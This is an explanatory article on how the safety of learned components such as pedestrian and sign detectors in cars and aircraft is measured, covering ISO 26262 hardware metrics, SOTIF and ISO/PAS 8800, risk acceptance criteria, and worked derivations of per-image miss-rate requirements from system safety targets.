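# Measuring the safety of learned components in autonomous systems when functional safety metrics do not apply

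## What functional safety metrics measure and where learned components fall outside them

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A *functional safety metric* is an integrity level, a hardware failure rate or a fault coverage figure that a functional safety standard defines. Makers of cars, trains and industrial machines use these metrics to show that a broken part will rarely hurt anyone. The general standard is IEC 61508, and carmakers use ISO 26262, which is adapted from it.

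Driver assistance systems, self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots now depend on *learned components*, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the pre-processing and post-processing around them. The usual example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Such a network can fail to detect a person crossing the road even when its hardware works and its code runs as written. Because nothing has malfunctioned, functional safety metrics do not count the missed detection. To show that the component is safe enough, developers need evidence that covers what these metrics leave out, such as error rates in stated conditions, estimates of the remaining risk and records from vehicles on the road.

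### From a hazard to an integrity level

A developer who follows ISO 26262 starts with the vehicle and comes to its components later. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the ways a function could malfunction (the car brakes hard for no reason, say), pair each one with a driving situation, and grade the resulting event on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, give the scales in this form:

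| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
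| 4 | | High probability | |

Exposure refers to the driving situation. It does not depend on how likely the fault is, because the analysis takes the fault as given and examines its consequences.

The three grades together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D. Events below level A get the label QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality processes are enough and the standard adds no safety requirement. Adding the three class numbers reproduces all 36 cells of the official table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Among the examples that Abbaspour and colleagues list, unintended airbag deployment is rated D and the loss of both rear lights is rated A.

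An integrity level therefore sets requirements that are stricter when a malfunction could do more harm. It does not measure how well a component performs. A chip maker who advertises "ASIL D" has met the requirements for the most serious class of hazard, but this does not show that the chip rarely produces wrong outputs.

### The three hardware metrics

Some functional safety requirements are numerical. Memory bits flip, solder joints crack and transistors age at rates that manufacturers can estimate from field returns and reliability handbooks. These rates are usually given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Part 5 of ISO 26262, which covers hardware, classifies these random faults by their effects.

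A single-point fault strikes a part that has no protection and leads straight to the hazard. A residual fault does the same in a part that has a protective mechanism, such as error-correcting memory, because the mechanism fails to catch that particular fault. A latent fault does no harm by itself, and neither the system nor the driver notices it. It becomes dangerous when a second fault arrives. With λ for failure rates, the three metrics are:

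```
Single-point fault metric:   SPFM = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ

Latent fault metric:         LFM  = 1 − λ_latent / (λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

Probabilistic metric for
random hardware failures:    PMHF ≈ λ_SPF + λ_RF + ½ · λ_latent · λ_m · T
```

Here λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, λ_SPF and λ_RF are the rates of single-point and residual faults, and λ_latent is the rate of latent faults. The last term of the PMHF covers the most common two-fault case, in which a protective mechanism fails undetected and the part it protects (failure rate λ_m) fails later within the lifetime T. The first two metrics evaluate the architecture by the fraction of safety-relevant faults that the design catches. The PMHF is an absolute rate, the average probability per hour that random faults violate the safety goal.

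At ASIL D, the ISO 26262 targets are a single-point fault metric (SPFM) of at least 99 percent, a latent-fault metric (LFM) of at least 90 percent, and a probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 failures per billion hours (10 FIT). At ASIL C, the targets are at least 97 percent, at least 80 percent and below 10⁻⁷ per hour, respectively.

### A processor that passes and a detector that fails

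In a hypothetical camera processor, the safety-related hardware has a failure rate of 500 FIT, with 400 FIT in the circuits that run a pedestrian detector and 100 FIT in the protective circuits around them. Faults that no protection catches account for 4 FIT, and latent faults in the protective circuits account for another 30 FIT.

The SPFM is 1 − 4/500, or 99.2 percent. The LFM is 1 − 30/496, or 94.0 percent. Over a lifetime of 10,000 operating hours the two-fault term adds only 0.06 FIT, so the PMHF comes to about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. All three figures meet level D. (The 10 FIT target applies to the whole chain from lens to brakes, so this one chip has already used two fifths of a budget that it shares with other parts.)

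Suppose the car must brake for a pedestrian once every 50 hours of driving, and its detector misses one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. Dangerous misses then occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 5,000 times the processor's PMHF, before accounting for an attentive driver or a second sensor. The three formulas don't count these misses because no hardware has failed.

Now suppose the same car moves to a district where people step into the road once in five hours, and the street lighting is so poor that the detector misses one in 100 of them. The dangerous misses rise a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁻³ per hour. The chip, code and network weights are the same as before, and so are the SPFM, LFM and PMHF.

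The hardware metrics are still needed for learned components, and measures of detection quality cannot replace them. A network runs on memory and arithmetic units that are subject to random faults, and a single flipped bit in the exponent of a stored weight can make the output badly wrong. Testing the network on a million images using healthy chips would not reveal this risk. Applying the metrics is harder than for ordinary code because many bit flips in a network have a negligible effect on its output. Engineers therefore have to determine, usually by injecting faults, which flips are dangerous enough to count in λ_RF. The formulas then apply unchanged.

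### Why software has no failure rate

Conventional software also falls outside the hardware metrics, a problem the standards addressed decades ago. According to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), functional safety focused on random hardware failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware. As software took over those functions, the focus shifted to systematic failures introduced during design and development. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation.

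A bug in a braking routine is a systematic fault. The routine does not wear out, but it fails every time it receives certain inputs and never on others. An hourly failure rate would mostly reflect how often those inputs occur, and it would no longer apply once the bug was fixed. The standards therefore call for a rigorous development process instead, with stricter reviews, more independent checks and more thorough tests at higher integrity levels. At level D, ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

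Process rigour works because engineers can usually rely on a written specification and readable code. The specification is complete enough for a reviewer to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Because the code is readable, someone who finds a fault can repair it without disturbing the rest.

### Why a trained network fits neither treatment

A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same image gives the same output apart from small numerical effects. Its errors are therefore systematic failures by the definition in TR 5469, but the software treatment of such failures applies only to the outer layers, the libraries and compilers that run the network.

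Learned components are hard to verify because they perform tasks that no one can fully specify. Developers train a network to recognize pedestrians, for example, because no one can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the U.S. National Academies, states that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. This set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two known inputs should get a response between their labels. Existing formal proof methods certify robustness only against narrow classes of image change, and according to the National Academies they do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

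Code coverage is also of little use for measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code that runs the network is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a single photograph of an empty car park executes nearly every line. When testers find that the network has missed a pedestrian, they have no faulty line to correct, so they retrain the network, which also changes its responses to other inputs.

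A network's miss rate resembles a hardware failure rate, but a developer cannot use it as λ because it lacks two properties that the formulas rely on. The first is stability. A capacitor fails at roughly the same rate on any street, whereas the detector in the example above became a hundred times worse when the car moved across town. The National Academies committee lists several reasons for such changes. Training favours common cases at the expense of accuracy on rare ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become more frequent. Training data may not cover all the operating conditions. A network can also rely on accidental clues, like the classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

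Errors in learned components are also not independent. Hardware designers reduce failure rates by duplicating parts, since two chips seldom suffer the same random fault at the same time. But two chips that run the same network on the same image will miss the same pedestrian, and a circuit that compares their outputs will not detect the error. Errors are also correlated across successive frames of a scene and across all cars in the fleet that run the same software version. Even if someone computed a λ for these errors, it could not be used in the two-fault term of the PMHF, which multiplies rates as though the faults were independent.

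### How far apart the two fields are

The National Academies committee attributes part of the difficulty to differences in how safety engineers and machine learning researchers work. Safety engineers model the whole system, write specifications, analyse each failure mode and try to remove uncertainty wherever they find it. Machine learning researchers mostly measure single components on shared benchmarks and aim for a low average error. The committee compares 97.0 percent correct classifications on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap, so engineers must design a system that reaches the target even though its learned components do not.

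That conclusion looks right, but the two numbers are a poor measure of the gap. The 97.0 percent is the top-five score of EfficientNet, a network from 2019, which means an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. With a single guess, its accuracy was about 84 percent. More important, benchmark accuracy is a fraction of images, while safety engineers usually state 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, and one wrong image may cause no harm. A car can tolerate missing a pedestrian in a few of 40 successive frames but not in all 40, and the benchmark score does not show how often it would miss all 40. To measure how far a detector is from its safety target, someone has to convert errors per image into harmful events per hour.

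### Harm without malfunction

The car industry calls the study of such hazards SOTIF, a name it used before it had a standard for machine learning. The name comes from the title of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard distinguishes two sources of this risk. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in what the designers decided the vehicle should do, as when they provide for painted lane markings but forget the temporary ones at roadworks. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of what a component can do that leads to a wrong output although nothing is broken, as with the pedestrian missed under poor street lighting.

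ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. Developers set an acceptance criterion, the most remaining risk the system may have at release, and then gather evidence that the system meets it.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, a working draft for the third edition of ISO 26262, keeps the series' existing scope of hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and notes that other safety standards can complement the series. ISO closed the comment period on the draft on 3 March 2026.

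Two further documents address learned components directly. TR 5469 states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It classifies AI by use and by technology, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints this classification unchanged as a national standard. The usage levels include A1, for AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, and D, for AI that has no influence on the safety function. Class I technology can follow existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional requirements and methods, which developers can identify. Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can include more than one class, since the software libraries under a network fall into Class I while the deep learning model itself more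 likely belongs in Class II or III. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is thus a level A1 use of technology that is Class II at best.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the counterpart for road vehicles. It takes both routes, extending ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. Its stated scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. This breadth is sensible because the line between malfunction and insufficiency is blurred in a learned component. If a detector misses wheelchair users because the annotators forgot to label them, one engineer will call it a development error and another a performance limit, although the danger to wheelchair users is the same.

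None of these documents defines an equivalent of level D for detectors. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that applications vary too widely, and the state of the art changes too quickly, to set detailed requirements for what makes the residual risk low enough. The document instead focuses on principles for building a project-specific argument.

Successors are under way, mostly at an early stage:

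- The second edition of ISO 21448 has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026, by the project listing for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.
- ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October it registered two parts of a full International Standard to follow it, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.
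- TR 5469, which only gives guidance, is to gain a companion with actual requirements, the technical specification TS 22440. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes its first part as a document for use alongside functional safety standards. The comment period for the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which holds examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.
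- A technical report devoted to measurement, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, became a project on 2 June 2026.

A developer who needs numbers in late 2026 therefore has to take them from research papers, company practice and neighbouring fields such as aviation.

### A QM function with a hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that a component with a QM rating can still be dangerous and so can need SOTIF analysis, contrary to a belief they consider common in the industry. Their example is hands-off driving, which steers the car on motorways while the driver takes both hands off the wheel but remains responsible. A learned perception module helps decide whether the car is on a suitable road.

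They analysed one event twice. In this event, a car is travelling on a motorway-like road close to a real motorway. The system wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the feature, which the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or an object.

The functional safety analysis rated unintended activation of the feature at severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2. These sum to 6, which gives a QM rating. The analysts set no safe state because the driver must check that the road is suitable. The SOTIF analysis gave the same event the same severity and controllability ratings, but ISO 21448 does not use an exposure class to screen out such events. Because both ratings are above zero, the developer must assess the residual risk. The analysts then used a cause tree to trace the collision back to a latent learning problem in the perception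 module.

The analysts may have graded the event too low. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves note that hands-off drivers may not know which road conditions the feature needs, and a controllability of 3 would have raised the event to level A. So would an exposure of 3, which seems plausible for commuters whose route follows a motorway. But a higher level would have brought more protection against malfunction, such as better fault detection in the hardware and stricter software reviews, and the perception module would have confused the two roads as often as before. An integrity level, whether low or high, therefore contains no information about perception errors.

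In this example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of discussion, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. They report no error rate from a real system. The requirements they derive for the module, as a proof of concept, show how ambiguous such requirements can be. The module must be right in at least 99 percent of its decisions about whether the road is suitable, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also update its confidence score at least five times a second, which makes 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a decision, 99 percent accuracy permits 1,800 wrong decisions, but the other limit permits only one. The two limits agree only if a "classification" means a whole episode of driving, which the requirement does not specify.

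There is a similar gap one level up, between the requirement and the system target. The paper's example of a system target is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. The requirement allows one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 kilometres an hour is one per thousand kilometres. It meets the target only if at most one in a thousand false classifications leads to an undesired event, and somebody would have to show that.

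### Measures from outside the standards

A *non-safety metric* is a measure that no functional safety standard defines as a measure of safety integrity, and that developers use all the same as evidence that a learned component is safe enough. The name describes its formal standing only; the rate at which a car overlooks pedestrians has everything to do with safety. The main measures of this kind, with the structure that joins them, are these:

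- Performance requirements begin with the rate of harm that a whole system may cause and work down to the error rate that its learned component may have.
- Consequence-weighted error metrics give more weight to a missed pedestrian just ahead of the car than to one on a distant pavement.
- Limits on operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, restrict where and when the system runs, so that developers can measure its performance for those conditions.
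- Residual risk estimates use tests, simulation and statistics to put a number on the harm that remains after all safety measures.
- Runtime monitor measures record how much hazard a mechanism removes when it rejects doubtful inputs or outputs during operation, how much it leaves, and how much useful operation it costs.
- Safety performance indicators and crash records show whether the claims that developers made before release still hold on the road.
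- A safety case joins these measures, and the hardware metrics with them, in one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

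## From a system safety target to a requirement on the learned component

The acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector depends on how much harm the whole car is allowed to cause, so that limit has to be set first. ISO 21448 leaves this to the developer, who may state the acceptance criterion in words or numbers.

### Four principles for an acceptable level of harm

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examined how the standard handles numerical criteria. They found that it offers four principles for justifying one:

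- *At least as good as existing systems* (GAMAB, from the French) means that a new system may cause no more risk than the system it replaces.
- *Positive risk balance* demands an improvement. An industry white paper that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews defines it as a lower remaining risk in traffic, including fewer crashes than an average human driver has.
- *As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) sets an upper limit that no system may exceed and a lower limit below which nobody needs to act. Between the two, developers must keep reducing the risk for as long as the benefit justifies the cost.
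- *Minimal endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about ten. Any one technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate.

In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) calculated figures for automated cars on German motorways. They estimate the present risk there at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre. They cite an upper ALARP limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the road death rate, and a lower limit of 10⁻⁷, roughly the chance of being struck by lightning. MEM gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year.

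If an automated car causes 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre and its owner travels 4,000 motorway kilometres a year, the average that Junietz and colleagues assume, then the owner's yearly risk is 4 × 10⁻⁶.

| Principle | Limit | The car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per km | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Pass |
| Positive risk balance | Below 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per km | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Pass |
| ALARP | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ per person-year | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Depends on the cost of further reduction |
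| MEM | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person-year | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Fail |

The car is a third safer than today's motorway traffic but still fails MEM. Human driving also fails, at about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The same car would pass if its owner drove only 2,000 kilometres a year. Part of the problem is the units. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes more generally that comparing a system's residual risk with such criteria is not straightforward, because some count deaths per year, others count severe accidents and others require only a positive balance.

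The answer also depends on whose risk counts. Junietz and colleagues would let the users of an automated car accept up to 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre, about 40 percent more than today, because users gain something in return. A car at that limit fails both comparisons with human driving. For other people on the road, who gain little, they allow only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year from new risks. As automated cars gain market share, each bystander meets more of them, so the limit per kilometre tightens. If all the fatal crashes of the car in the table counted as new risk, it would meet the limit for bystanders only until such cars made up about 6 percent of traffic.

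Regulators have not set a numerical target either. The UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They require manufacturers to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), that it performs at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft used the phrase "competent and careful", as summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is presumably a higher standard than the average driver used in positive risk balance, since average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. But nobody has a crash rate for competent and careful drivers, and the draft rules rely more on the safety case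 and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs.

### From accepted harm to a rate of dangerous behaviour

Suppose a developer settles on 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from one kind of crash. Nobody can check this directly before release, because showing it with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 million hours of driving without such a death. Developers therefore convert the acceptance criterion into a *validation target*, a measurable test result that they take to show that the criterion is met. An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example of the conversion:

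```
A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

τ   = −ln(1 − α) / R_HB
```

A_H is the accepted rate of harm. R_HB is the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as braking hard for no reason. The three probabilities are the chance that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm (for example, with another car close behind), the chance that nobody then brings the event under control, and the chance that the harm has the severity assumed in the criterion. The second line gives the test effort τ needed for confidence α, assuming that the behaviour occurs at random times and that it never occurs during the test.

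If each of the three probabilities is 0.1, the tolerable rate of needless braking is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 300,000 test hours without an instance are enough. This reduces the test effort by a factor of a thousand, but the reduction depends entirely on the three probabilities, which the annex assumes are known from field data.

Putze and colleagues object to this assumption. The probabilities depend on the car under test, since even its exposure to a scenario depends on the routes it chooses. In one of their examples, plates of ice fall from a truck ahead. A car that prefers motorways follows more trucks, so a figure from other vehicles would be wrong for it. They also object that the formula covers a single hazardous behaviour when most harms have several. The ice can injure passengers because the car followed too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. Their replacement adds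 up all the known paths to a harm H:

```
P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)
```

T is a triggering condition (ice on the truck), B is a hazardous behaviour and E is a hazardous event. The sum is an upper bound because it may count overlapping paths twice. Every factor needs its own evidence or a reason why none is needed, so one validation target is no longer enough. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk similarly, by multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequence for each scenario in which the car may drive and summing the results.

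These formulas still describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that ISO 21448 uses the phrase "performance targets" for the vehicle's components but never defines it. The clearest published derivation of a requirement on a neural network from a system safety target comes from aviation.

### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

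Aviation starts from a *quantitative safety objective*, the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event per hour, flight or operation. Regulatory guidance sets this limit according to the severity of the event. A catastrophic failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A minor failure, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, is acceptable at 10⁻³ per flight hour.

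Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies this scheme to a system that alerts the crew when a taxiing aircraft nears a restricted area. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for no-entry signs. The design and most of the figures come from a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A missing alert counts as minor because the pilots also watch for the signs and the alert is a second line of defence. Pai leaves the system's automatic braking out of the analysis.

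The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the analysis halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this objective per taxi operation, but after the halving it is in effect the chance of missing any one sign.

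Engineers normally put only hardware failures into such a tree, since software has no failure rate. Pai puts the learned component in as well and gets its failure probability from the inputs, because the images vary and some of them lead to wrong answers:

```
Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)
```

The sum runs over all possible images x. The indicator 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets image x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability of encountering that image in use. Machine learning researchers already estimate this sum when they measure the error rate on a test set, so safety engineers can use the same number. The estimate holds only while the mix of images the aircraft encounters stays the same.

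### Twelve images, six detections

The system uses twelve images to recognize a sign because that is how many it can capture while the aircraft still has room to stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². The detector has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognize the sign, enough time for twelve images at about ten a second.

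Post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, the number of misses M follows a binomial distribution:

```
P(sign missed) = P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ    for i = 7 to 12
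```

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. With p = 0.124, the term for exactly seven misses is 1.84 × 10⁻⁴, the term for eight is 0.16 × 10⁻⁴, and the remaining terms add about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴. The total of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ just meets the objective. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1 to leave a margin. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the fault tree's limit. In a test report, this requirement is a recall (the share of signs present that the network detects) of at least 0.9 per image.

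A recall of 0.9 is modest for a safety function, but it suffices here because the voting rule can confirm a sign even when the network misses it in some images. The network could miss about 17 percent of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8 percent if seven were required. However, a lower threshold would let more false alerts through, and Pai's derivation covers only taxiing scenes in which a sign is present. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until the derivation includes false alerts and wrong classifications.

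Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead and arrived at a miss rate of 0.19, with five detections needed to confirm. In the binomial formula, these values give 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective that Pai uses.

Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses within the twelve images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses exceed the limit. A network that misses each image independently with a probability of 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11 percent of sets, so the limit cannot apply to every set of twelve.

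### When the misses come together

The binomial formula depends heavily on errors being independent between images. For a network that misses a sign in one image in 50 (p = 0.02), it gives a 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of missing the sign overall, which is in the range required in aviation for catastrophic failures. By this calculation, the network would seem to meet almost any safety target.

But consecutive images of the same sign are very similar. If the sign is faded, or the sun is low behind it, the network is likely to miss it in image after image. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all twelve images or none, voting doesn't help. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then becomes a miss rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the objective.

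The truth lies somewhere between these extremes. A common way to model partial correlation is to give each sign its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1, so that some signs are easy throughout the approach and others hard throughout. The wider the spread of the distribution, the stronger the correlation between any two images of the same sign:

| Correlation between misses | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the objective |
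|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Just within it |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

The margin between 0.124 and 0.1 therefore allows for a correlation of about 0.01. Twelve pictures of one sign, taken by the same moving camera in little more than a second, are almost certainly more strongly correlated than that.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends assuming that they are. Pai argues that the formula serves only to *specify* the requirements, which meet the safety objective by construction. Testers must *verify* the requirements with real, correlated image sequences and may not use the binomial model to do so. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between a component that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from it describe the worst tolerable behaviour.

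One of Pai's ten requirements is the original objective itself, at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs. Testers can check it directly by running whole approaches to real signs and counting the signs missed. Their data will already include the correlation, so they need no formula, but they will need many thousands of approaches.

The rest of the defence is weaker. A network could miss one sign in ten in all twelve images and detect the others in every image. It would have the required recall of 0.9 but miss 500 times as many signs as allowed. The argument from random behaviour doesn't exclude this network, because it is neither always right nor always wrong. A recall of 0.9 isn't necessary either. A network that missed each sign in the six most distant images but detected it in the six nearest would have a recall of only 0.5, yet it would never miss a sign completely.

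So the miss rate per image is a sensible starting point for design, but the evidence for safety has to come from the miss rate per sign. The share of signs that are hard on every image matters most. If the network misses the other signs with probability 0.1 per image, independently across images, the objective allows about 1.5 hard signs in 10,000.

### A linking argument for cars

Published safety cases for automated driving have often lacked this kind of derivation. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier template that included the claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its object detector recognizes traffic lights in 87 percent of images, but did not connect the two figures. The paper develops a general argument for linking vehicle-level safety claims to claims about perception components.

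Their argument starts with an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. They treat it as a budget and share it among *hazardous misperception patterns*, each of which pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would make the car do something dangerous in it. A remainder covers crashes that the hazard analysis overlooked. The share of each pattern is a product of three bounds:

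```
share of a pattern ≥ (how often the scenario occurs)
                     × (how often the error sequence occurs in it)
                     × (how often that leads to a crash)
```

Only the middle factor depends on the component. Salay and colleagues break it down further by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as rain or glare, and then convert errors per sequence into errors per frame.

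One worked example covers a single pattern, a stopped car ahead, and uses PointPillars, a lidar-based detector that processes ten frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision at 40 km/h. A tracker behind the detector keeps track of each car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach.

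In 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent after an allowance for sampling error. At that higher rate, the binomial formula gives a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for 14 or more misses in 55. Only 67 frames came from crowded scenes. The measured miss rate there was slightly lower, at 4.5 percent, but the allowance raised it to 11 percent and the probability to 2.06 × 10⁻³. Weighting the two probabilities by how common each kind of scene is gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴ per approach to a stopped car.

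Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres. At 40 km/h that makes 80 an hour, and the bound becomes 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in about 125 hours. That is too high to justify releasing a car, but the detector may be better than this suggests, because the analysis assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash after every sequence with 14 misses. About 89 percent of the bound comes from crowded scenes, largely because 67 frames is a small sample. Although the number itself is not useful, the developer can see from the derivation that collecting data from crowded scenes should come before trying to improve the network.

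The linking argument relies on the same independence assumption used for the sign detector. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but say it fails for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If one in every 1,000 stopped vehicles were never detected, this alone would raise the rate of dangerous misses to 10⁻³ per approach, ten times Salay and colleagues' bound.

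### Why a crash target is hard to divide

A hardware failure-rate budget can be split into shares that add up to the total. The camera processor's failure rate does not depend on which brakes the car has, so each supplier can work to its own share independently.

Perception, planning and control cannot share a crash target like this, because the effect of an error in one depends on how the others respond to it. In the stopped-car example, if the tracker dropped a car after four missed frames instead of nine, nine misses would be enough for a crash. In uncrowded scenes, the same formula would then give a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻², about 900 times higher than before, even though the detector and its miss rate are unchanged. Braking also matters. The car in the study brakes at no more than 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, far below what ordinary cars manage on a dry road, and stronger braking would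 have left time for more misses.

The planner also affects how often perception faces a difficult scene, since it chooses the route, speed and following distance. Perception affects its own future inputs too. If a car brakes late because it detected an obstacle late, its next images come from a position it would not have reached with a better detector. A failed solder joint does not affect the failure rates of its neighbours in these ways.

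A collision can happen without any single component failing. Suppose a detector places a cyclist 40 centimetres too far to the right, the planner leaves a gap that would have been just wide enough, and the steering drifts by 20 centimetres. Each component may be within its own tolerance when the car hits the cyclist. Engineers can avoid this by making each tolerance strict enough that even the worst-case errors combined would not cause a collision, but a car designed this way throughout may be too cautious to drive in a city.

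Automotive researchers often handle these dependencies with a contract for each component. A contract for a pedestrian detector might guarantee that it finds people within a certain distance and locates them to within a certain error. The contract may assume a camera image of known quality and a later stage that compares the detector's results over time and with radar. The detector's target must then be strict enough to keep the chance that both the detector and the later stage miss the same person acceptably low.

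A contract makes the dependencies visible, so engineers know which guarantees to recheck when the tracker or the brakes change, but it doesn't supply the target values. In a review of this work, Pai finds that it gives examples of metrics and target values but little explanation of how the values follow from the safety objectives. For now, a road-vehicle developer has to choose the planner, the tracker and the brakes, derive the detector's miss rate from them as Salay and colleagues did, and repeat the derivation whenever any of the three changes.

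## Weighting a component's errors by the harm they can cause

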